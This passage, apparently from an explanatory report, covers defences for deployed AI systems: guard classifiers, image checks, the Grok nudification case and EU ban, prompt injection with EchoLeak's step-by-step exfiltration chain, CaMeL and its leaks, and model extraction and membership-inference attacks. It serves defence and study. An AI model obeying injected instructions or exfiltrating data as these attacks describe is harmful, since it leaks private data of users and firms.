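A single odd word could set off a probe that scored each token alone, so the researchers smooth its scores over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in operation. The training labels also apply only to whole exchanges. If two answers share a harmless opening and one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% during the opening, because half of its examples with that opening are labelled "harmful". The researchers therefore give more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to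 be harmful, so it can give the opening a low score and raise the score when the text turns dangerous.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, before either becomes a probability, as

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tried this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, running the system alongside the existing one to see what it would do. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. That 0.05% would include both correct and mistaken flags, so it does not show what share of them were correct.

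The two stages seem to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This partly addresses the warning by Vassilev and colleagues that a prompt which fools one language model may also fool another that screens it. But both stages were trained on the same kind of data, and Anthropic's hired attackers still found one serious gap in the final system.

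### Guard models that anyone can run

Only whoever runs the main model can read its activations, so a firm that rents a language model for its company assistant needs a classifier that works on text alone. Several developers release such classifiers for free, including Alibaba with *Qwen3Guard*. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), most open guard models classify a response only once it is complete, so Alibaba added a streaming version that checks each token as it is generated.

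The firm's software would send an employee's question to the assistant and the guard at the same time. One part of the guard labels the question, and the software decides whether to continue. If it does, another part of the guard labels every token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The operator chooses how to handle potentially controversial tokens. A homework helper for children might stop at them, while a law firm's assistant might stop only at unsafe ones.

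Other guards are much smaller. *GLiGuard* (2026) checks a text once and reports whether it is safe, what kind of harm it involves, which jailbreak technique a prompt uses and whether an answer is a refusal. On nine benchmarks, its scores came close to those of models 23 to 90 times its size, and it processed text 16 times as fast. Its developers still want to make it less sensitive to harmless trigger words and better at recognising harmful requests framed as role play. The benchmark scores combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are right. Harmful text usually makes up a far larger share of safety benchmarks than of real traffic, so a larger share of flags will be wrong in use.

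Most guard models estimate the probability of a label given the text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reverses this with LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely the text would be if it were safe or unsafe, then compares the two probabilities. LLaDA-Guard therefore has to model the whole text under each label, while an ordinary guard model only has to predict a one-word verdict.

An open guard model comes with its developer's policy. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, sorts prompts and answers into 14 hazard categories. No general list of hazards covers a company's own secrets, such as an unannounced merger. A guard for harmful content would also pass a false summary of the company's parental leave policy, because nothing in the summary looks dangerous. Such screening mainly addresses misuse and does much less to protect confidentiality and integrity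 inside a firm.

### Checking images

The provider of an image generator can check the prompt before using any compute to generate an image. A list of banned words catches the most obvious requests, and a language model can catch paraphrases. But a harmless-sounding prompt can still produce a forbidden image, so providers also check the result.

One common check uses embeddings. A separate network turns the picture into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding, in such a way that pictures with similar content get similar lists. If the network has learned from pictures with captions, it also gives a phrase and a matching picture similar lists. The provider can therefore represent a forbidden subject by the embedding of a phrase such as "a naked person", and compare it with each finished picture:

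similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing in common. The software discards any picture that scores above a threshold. The open image generator Stable Diffusion came with a checker like this, but people who ran the program on their own computers could delete it. A guard model can also judge the picture directly, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* extends this to video and audio.

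Another check is hash matching, which IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* describes as comparing uploads with databases of material already identified as illegal. The kind of cryptographic hash that protects a model file would work poorly for pictures, because changing one pixel would change the hash completely. Image services often use perceptual hashes instead, which stay nearly the same when a picture is resized or compressed. The services count two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in only a few bits.

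Hash matching can stop a user from uploading a known abuse image for the generator to alter, and can stop a picture from spreading after someone reports it. It does little against a newly generated picture, because no database contains it yet. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images of child abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, plans to require more hash matching from early 2027. In some cases it will also require automated tools that look for previously unknown material, according to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*.

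Likeness checks screen for real people. The provider can refuse prompts that contain certain names, or compare faces in the finished picture with reference photographs of politicians and celebrities. Private individuals are harder to protect this way because the provider has no photographs of them, and collecting everyone's face would create a privacy problem. When a user uploads a photograph for editing, however, the provider can treat anyone in it as a real person and refuse certain changes without identifying them.

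Developers can also try to remove a concept from the model. In one method, they retrain an image generator so that a prompt for the concept has the same effect as an empty prompt. This aims to make the model unable to produce the unwanted picture, whereas a filter discards the picture afterwards. The change stays in the model file when somebody downloads it. However, removal can damage related concepts, and anyone with the file and some suitable pictures can try to train the concept back in.

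### Grok in early 2026

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X could give its chatbot Grok a photograph of a real person and have it change or remove the clothes. Grok, a product of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% to be 18 or younger.

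The 2% is a rough figure because another AI model, Google's Gemini, estimated the ages. A picture of someone in a swimsuit is also not necessarily illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok users made and spread on X at 23,000 or more.

Several standard checks would have missed many of these pictures. A nudity filter allows bikinis, a list of celebrities doesn't include a user's classmate, and a new picture doesn't match the hash of any known image. The abuse was clear from the whole exchange, in which someone uploaded a photograph of a clothed person and asked for fewer clothes. A check that compared the result with the request and the original photograph could have caught it, for the same reason that Anthropic's exchange classifier catches answers that look innocent on their own.

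The failure was also organisational. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle judges that the company had either removed Grok's guardrails or never built them.

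Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. That month, according to an account Ofcom gave in October, xAI blocked the standalone Grok service from generating or showing images of real people in revealing clothes. The restriction covers the combination of a real person and revealing clothes, which the simpler checks miss, but xAI introduced it after the pictures had spread. After further talks with Ofcom, the company stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images with Grok's standalone image generator.

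The Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots, so Ofcom could not investigate how people made illegal images in the standalone service. It could investigate X, and it asked how the company had assessed the risk, how easily users could report illegal images and how moderators dealt with the reports. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). By October 2026 Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not yet decided whether X broke the law.

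In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Ireland's data protection authority opened its own inquiry. The Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, was still open in early December.

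### The EU's ban on intimate imagery

The EU also changed the law. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not cover such images. The Council, which represents the member states, added a ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament included a similar one, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The EU ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell such a system in the EU, put it into service or use it for these purposes. Cuatrecasas notes an exception for changes to existing material that don't expose more of the person or alter the nature of the sexual activity. Applying the exception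 requires comparing the material before and after the change.

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the ban applies to a provider if generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. For a general-purpose image generator, one chance image would presumably not meet the second condition, but a prompt that reliably undresses people in uploaded photographs probably would. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* adds that providers need "adequate technical safeguards", such as abuse detection, to sell such systems. In effect, the ban makes output controls a condition of selling an image generator in the EU.

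National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services. The Commission's draft guidelines on interpreting the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

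In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox for users to confirm they had consent. In a test of ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person, none rejected the picture for its content and six produced a nude version for free. This doesn't prove that the sites would have undressed a real person without consent, since the test involved no real person whose consent was needed. Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use photographs that real people have donated for the purpose.

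At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that once somebody has downloaded such a model, the refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs of a hosted service no longer apply. The new operator would have to add a screening classifier voluntarily, and a nudifier site makes its money from the pictures the classifier would block.

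## Limiting what an untrusted output can reach

Screening classifiers check for outputs that are dangerous in themselves, such as instructions for making a weapon. But a company assistant can also do harm with outputs that look ordinary, such as a web link, a database query or an email. Many security engineers therefore design the surrounding system as if an attacker had written the model's output. They ask what the worst possible output could do, then remove the permissions and connections that output would need to do harm. For example, if the assistant has no way to send email outside the firm, a prompt telling it to do so will fail even if nobody detects the prompt.

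One reason to work this way is that attackers can keep trying. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Suppose an attacker sends 500 differently worded emails, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector. The chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. If the assistant lacks the permission that the attack needs, the attack will fail however many emails are sent.

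### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Like SQL injection, to which Vassilev and colleagues compare it, prompt injection turns data into commands. Developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. If a staff website looks up an employee's remaining leave, for example, the query has a placeholder for the name:

```
SELECT days_left FROM leave WHERE name = ?
```

The database parses the query before it inserts the name, so it treats the name only as a value to look up, whatever the name contains.

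A language model has no such stage. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it may lead developers to expect an equally complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to give priority to the operator's instructions, but the model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

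He prefers to see the model as a "confused deputy", a program that people can trick into using, on their behalf, privileges they lack. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers should rely on safeguards outside the model that always apply the same rule. He endorses a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email should then have no more access to personnel files than the stranger has.

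David C still recommends making injection harder and logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests not using a language model for it.

His argument is about how current models work and does not prove that prompt injection is permanent. Newer models resist it better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases with injected instructions against each of five models. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks designed for it.

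### EchoLeak from email to network request

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees, who didn't have to click on anything. The vulnerability, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's messages and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace the attack through four steps, each of which a suitable control could have interrupted.

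| Step | What happened | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside message | The email contained instructions worded like an ordinary request to a colleague. Microsoft's injection classifier missed them. | Keep mail from outside senders out of the assistant's search index |
| Retrieval | The employee later asked Copilot a question, and the search step put the email into the same prompt as internal material. | Remove access to internal files while outside text is in the prompt |
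| Output | Copilot wrote an image link with confidential data in its address. A filter for outside links did not recognise the format. | Display no links or images whose addresses the model has composed |
| Network request | The employee's software fetched the image automatically. A Microsoft Teams service on its list of permitted addresses relayed the request to the attacker's server. | Turn off automatic image loading, or permit no address that relays requests elsewhere |

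Reddy and Gujral link these steps to controls in NIST's catalogue, including input validation for the email, least privilege for retrieval, and limits on information flow for the answer and the network request. Input validation is the weakest, because the validator would have to recognise an instruction that reads like normal business mail. The other controls could have stopped the leak even if the model had fully followed the email's instructions.

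Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak shows what an attacker could have done to a deployed product but is not evidence of actual theft.

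Two of the defences that failed were fixed rules. The link filter covered one way of writing a link but not another, and the list of permitted addresses included one that would fetch pages from anywhere. Safeguards outside the model can therefore also have gaps, which may go unnoticed. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check meant to restrict an agent's emails to approved recipients. The check never ran because it looked for a field named "recipient", while the email tool's field was named "recipients". A safer rule blocks the action unless the check has run and approved it.

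The same kind of leak has appeared more than once. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024, that let an attacker hide data in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, six months before Aim Security found EchoLeak. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Amazon Q assistant more broadly, by not rendering links at all. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a firm monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. Requests have to be controlled at the point where they leave, which a hosted service's customer may not be able to do.

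Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak needed all three, so the designer of a company assistant can choose which one to give up. An assistant that answers personnel questions can probably do without the web, and one that researches competitors doesn't need the personnel files.

### Treating output like input from a stranger

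OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes web-security guidance, advises developers to treat a model like any other user and check what it sends to other software. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* mostly recommends established techniques, which vary with where the output is going.

If the output goes to a web page, the program should encode it for display. In HTML, for example, "<" can start a command to the browser, so the program replaces it with "&amp;lt;", which the browser displays as a plain symbol. If an attacker gets the model to write a script, the browser then shows the script as text instead of running it. A content security policy adds a second barrier by limiting the addresses from which the browser may load material, although EchoLeak got through such a policy.

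When another program needs only a few facts from an AI system, developers can require a fixed format. A maintenance assistant might have to return a pump number from 1 to 400 and a priority of "low" or "high". The receiving program rejects anything else, so an accepted answer cannot contain a link or a command, though it could still name the wrong pump.

For a database, developers can write a parameterised query and let the model supply only the values. This doesn't help if users expect the model to write whole queries, because the query itself may then be the attack. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it. Developers could instead run the model's queries through an account that has read-only access to certain tables.

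Code generated by a model needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own limits on memory and running time. If the code only has to analyse a spreadsheet, the sandbox needs neither a network connection nor any passwords, so hostile code can't steal passwords or send data out. But a sandbox protects only the machine that runs the code, so somebody still has to review any code that a developer copies into the firm's own software.

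Code written by a model can also refer to software packages that don't exist. Programs commonly rely on packages from public collections, and a model may invent a plausible name for one. An attacker who learns of the name can publish malware under it and wait for developers to install it. Checking that the package exists would then give false reassurance. A firm can instead install packages only from an approved list and compare each file's hash with the approved one. Approval can depend on how old a package is, who maintains it and whether anybody has reviewed it. A genuine package that is new to the firm may have to wait for approval.

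Poor output handling can also damage availability. OWASP gives the example of a chatbot that passes its raw answers to an extension with administrative functions. One answer causes the extension to shut down for maintenance, although the user never asked for that and the chatbot didn't need that command.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

Safe formatting is enough for an assistant that only displays answers. An agent also carries out a series of actions, so text it reads at one step can influence what it does at the next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that achieve this, each giving up a different amount of flexibility.

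An action selector is the most restrictive design. The model picks an action from a fixed list, such as "show the leave policy" or "show my remaining leave", and never receives the result. A hostile document can't influence the choice because the model never reads it. However, the assistant can't handle requests its developers didn't anticipate.

A plan-then-execute agent commits to its steps before it reads anything untrusted. If an employee asks it to email her manager a summary of the leave policy, the plan might be to find the policy, summarise it and email the summary to the manager. Instructions in the policy document can't add another email to the plan, but they can still change the summary's content.

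A map-reduce design reads each document in a large collection with a separate model call, which may return only a narrow answer, such as a number or "yes". Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this design suitable for résumé screening. An instruction hidden in one résumé could raise that applicant's score but could not affect how the system reads the others.

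Willison's 2023 dual-LLM design is more flexible. A privileged model plans the task and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, as in "send $summary to the manager", and ordinary software fills in the text when it sends the email. Code-then-execute extends this design by having the privileged model write a complete program for the task.

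These designs rely on the user's request being safe, but users can be hostile or paste in text without noticing what it contains. Context minimisation reduces that risk by removing the request before the model writes its final answer. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a price and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, discards the customer's words and has the model present only the search results.

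### How CaMeL tracks where each value came from

Separating the privileged model from the quarantined model doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data that the plan uses. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and if an attacker has edited them, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send a confidential document to that address without deviating from its plan.

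CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, addresses this problem. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which for Bob's document might look like this in simplified form:

```
notes    = read_notes("last meeting")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title    = quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
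document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these labels record where the value came from and who may read it. The quarantined model derived the address from the notes, so the address gets its label from them. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call. It might send the document immediately to an address that the firm trusts, but ask the employee to approve an unknown one. The quarantined model's answer can't change its own label, however persuasive the text in the notes is.

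Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show the underlying logic with just two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value can have either, both or neither. If a program combines values a and b, the result gets every mark that either of them had:

label(result) = label(a) ∪ label(b)

A summary of a confidential salary file {S} and an outsider's email {U} has both labels, {U, S}. To protect integrity, one policy could block any email whose recipient address is labeled U. To protect confidentiality, another could block text labeled S from being sent outside the firm. Software can enforce both policies without understanding the summary.

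The plan fixes which actions the agent can take and in what order (the control flow), while the labels govern which values end up in those actions (the data flow). An attack on data flow can succeed even if the user wanted every step, as with Bob's address, so CaMeL needs the labels as well as the plan.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and 35 attacker goals. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

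Later tests agree about CaMeL's security, but most find a larger drop in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but that version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival system SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison, and another adaptation of CaMeL might have done better. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed, so results depend heavily on whether the checks are on.

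Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without the policies in systems where agents delegate work to other agents. Average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The drop may therefore shrink further as models improve, though the trend was not perfectly regular.

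CaMeL's drawbacks arise partly because its planner has to write code for tool outputs it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding how to use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked acceptably. CaMeL cannot handle some requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text. It also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

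Firms also have to write and maintain the policies, as CaMeL's developers acknowledge. If the policies refer too many decisions to users, people may approve requests without reading them.

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second summarised the results, and a third sent the message. An instruction in the database could not change the first two agents' plans, but the summary became part of the third agent's request. That agent treated it as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data and having the interpreter block tool outputs from the instruction channel. After that change, no attacks succeeded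 in their tests. The change reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

Software that operates a computer through its screen is harder to protect. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but an instruction to click at certain coordinates might open a document or delete it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a program in advance, with branches for many possible screens. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could still make the program take a branch that led to a malicious site. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among the planned actions instead of adding a new one.

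*INFUSE* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style defence did not measurably reduce successful attacks on agents that run shell commands. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL. One possible reason for the result is that a single shell command can read, change or send almost anything, so a policy has little basis for distinguishing safe uses from harmful ones.

Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks in CaMeL's tracking. A program might set a flag to "rich" in advance and clear it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so CaMeL does not label the flag secret even though it reveals that the balance is high. A loop that retries after a refusal can also leak a secret, because whether the policy refuses an attempt can reveal one bit of it, and further attempts can reveal more. An outsider can't easily get the planner to write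 such a program, but CaMeL has no mathematical proof that rules out these leaks. Garby and colleagues built an agent with machine-checked proofs for its tracking, and two of 1,296 attacks on it still succeeded.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies manipulated output as another gap. If a company document contains a hidden instruction to misstate the parental leave policy, the quarantined model may write a false summary. CaMeL can stop that summary from reaching an outsider or triggering a payment, but not from reaching the employee who asked for it, who is entitled to read it.

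### Restricted modes in commercial assistants

The design patterns and CaMeL are for developers, and Willison regrets that neither helps end users. Some commercial assistants now offer users a simpler choice. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare versions of ChatGPT, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as an optional setting for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams.

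Lockdown Mode limits or turns off live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. ChatGPT can still browse stored copies of web pages. Even a request to read a live page can carry data out in the page's address, as in EchoLeak, but reading a stored copy sends no request outside OpenAI's network. Because it disables Deep Research, Lockdown Mode would also have blocked the route that ShadowLeak used.

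The mode removes external communication but still allows access to private data and untrusted content. It protects confidentiality better than integrity, because a stored web page can still contain instructions that make the answer false. Administrators can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, where work depends on them. Each exception may let private data out again, so it is safer to let an app read a calendar than to let it send invitations to outsiders.

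OpenAI uses an "Elevated Risk" label for features that stay on. Developers who give its coding assistant, Codex, internet access see the label next to the settings that control which sites Codex may contact and which types of request it may make. The label only warns developers, while the list of permitted sites limits where Codex can send data, provided none of those sites will pass it on to somebody else.

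### When a failure score opens a work order

The pump model already resembles an action selector, because its score only determines whether the software opens a work order. Nobody can use a sensor reading to make the model send an email. But a false score can still waste money or leave a failing pump in service, so the plant has to limit which decisions depend on the score alone.

Suppose the maintenance team can visit 12 of the plant's 400 pumps a day. If an attacker, or a faulty software update, pushed every score above the 0.7 threshold, the software would open more than a month's work at once. The plant could limit the number of orders that the model may open each day, and limit the cost of each. The greatest direct cost would then be

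greatest daily cost = maximum orders per day × maximum cost per order

A limit on orders doesn't protect against falsely low scores, which cause needed servicing to be missed, so the plant also needs a minimum level of servicing that the model can't reduce. Visiting every pump at least once every 90 days takes about 4.4 visits a day, so the plant could reserve five of its 12 daily visits for these checks and let the model assign the other seven. If each visit costs at most £500, false alarms would waste at most £3,500 a day, and a falsely low score could leave a pump unchecked for at most 90 days. An attacker could still fill all seven places with healthy pumps, leaving none for a pump that is about to fail. The software should therefore alert an engineer when far more pumps than usual exceed the threshold.

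Some actions need a condition as well as a limit. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a program that checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs, for example to confirm that nobody disconnects a computer without approval. For the plant, a similar rule might be

AG(stop_pump ⇒ approved)

where AG means "at every point on every possible path". If some path through the plan allows the software to stop a pump without approval, the checker reports that path so that somebody can correct it. This is easier for the plant than for a general assistant, because engineers write the work-order procedure once and can check it before they install it.

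These limits are harder to rely on if the plant replaces the fixed procedure with a language model that reads technicians' notes along with the scores and writes the orders. A sentence in a note could then change which part the model orders or which pump it selects. The plant could have a quarantined model extract the pump number and fault code from each note, and leave the decision to the original software.

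## Limiting what each answer reveals

Permissions control where an output can go, but they can't prevent leaks through answers the system is supposed to give. Suppose a firm sells access to its applicant-scoring model. Customers are entitled to the scores, but they may be able to use them to rebuild the model or work out whose records it learned from. Privacy researchers therefore try to reduce what each answer discloses and, where they can, prove a limit on it. A proof, unlike a test, also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

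### How exact probabilities give a model away

With three inputs, the pump model has four numbers to protect: three weights and the constant b. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

An attacker who chooses the inputs and gets back the exact probability p knows everything in this equation except those four numbers. Four answers are therefore enough to recover the whole model, provided the inputs give four independent equations. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) states that d + 1 random queries are enough, with high probability, to recover a logistic model with d inputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) introduced this attack when most commercial prediction services returned confidence values.

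Attackers often copy a model to help them reach another goal. For example, a dishonest applicant with a copy of a firm's screening model could test rewordings of a résumé in private, and the firm would never see the failed attempts.

The simplest defence is to round the score. A plant that opens a work order above 70% loses almost nothing if the model returns 73% instead of 73.1846%, but each answer gives the attacker a range instead of an exact equation. An answer of 50% fixes the equation's right-hand side to within 0.02, while an answer of 98% leaves it between about 3.66 and 4.18. The attacker can narrow these ranges by asking more questions, especially about inputs that score near 50%, so rounding increases the number of questions needed to make a good copy but doesn't rule one out.

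The service can go further and return only a label, such as "advance" or "reject". The attacker then has to search for the inputs at which the label changes. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), attacks that work without confidence values need up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving attacks. Copying the pump model would then take up to 400 queries, which an attacker could hide by requesting an extra 200 forecasts a day for two days. A screening model with 500 inputs is easier to protect, because copying it could take about 50,000 labels instead of 501 exact scores. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, an attacker using one account could need more than 16 months instead of six days.

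The firm can also look for unusual patterns, such as hundreds of nearly identical applicants or combinations of inputs that no real person would have. But attackers can use realistic inputs and spread their queries over many accounts. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and detection. They also describe attacks that measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions while it runs a model, which no restriction on the answers would prevent.

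### Why a label can still reveal who was in the data

Models usually fit the records they were trained on better than new ones, and membership inference exploits this difference. In the simplest version, the attacker submits a record whose correct label is known and guesses that it was in the training data if the model predicts that label. Suppose the model is right about 99% of its training records and 80% of other records. With equal numbers of each, the attacker's guess is right 59.5% of the time. The attack is weak because it wrongly identifies 80% of the other records as training records, but it needs only one predicted label per record.

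In a better attack, the attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the record and notes when the label changes. Records from the training data tend to keep their label under larger changes, so the attacker can use this stability in place of the missing confidence score. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that such attacks could match those that use confidence scores, though one of its tests used 10,000 queries. It also found that every attack became weaker as the training set grew, because the model then treated training records and unseen records more alike.

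A query limit would hinder an attack that needs thousands of variations. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks typically needed many queries and struggled to identify many members without misidentifying many non-members as members. It proposes a "one-shot" attack, so a firm can't assume that a low query limit makes it safe to release labels.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, takes a different approach. It requires the result of an analysis to be about equally likely whether or not one person's data is included. Near and Darais (2023) explain the definition in the draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226). In the form that developers of AI models commonly use, it is

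Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is a procedure with some randomness, such as training a model. D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together. The number δ is an extra allowance, which should be tiny. Near and Darais point out that if δ is greater than 1/n, a procedure can satisfy the definition even if it publishes the complete record of one random person out of n.

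A simple way to protect a published count is to add random noise. If a firm reports exactly how many applicants have declared a disability, and the count rises from 41 to 42 on a day when only one person applies, everyone who knows about the application learns that person's status. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the firm can add noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the report might be 40 on one day and 43 on the next, whether or not that person declared a disability.

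Training a model takes more work. In ordinary training, each example contributes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that example. The usual private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, shortens any gradient gᵢ that is longer than a fixed length C. It then adds the gradients of a batch of B examples, adds noise and takes the average:

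update direction = (1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/|gᵢ|) + noise]

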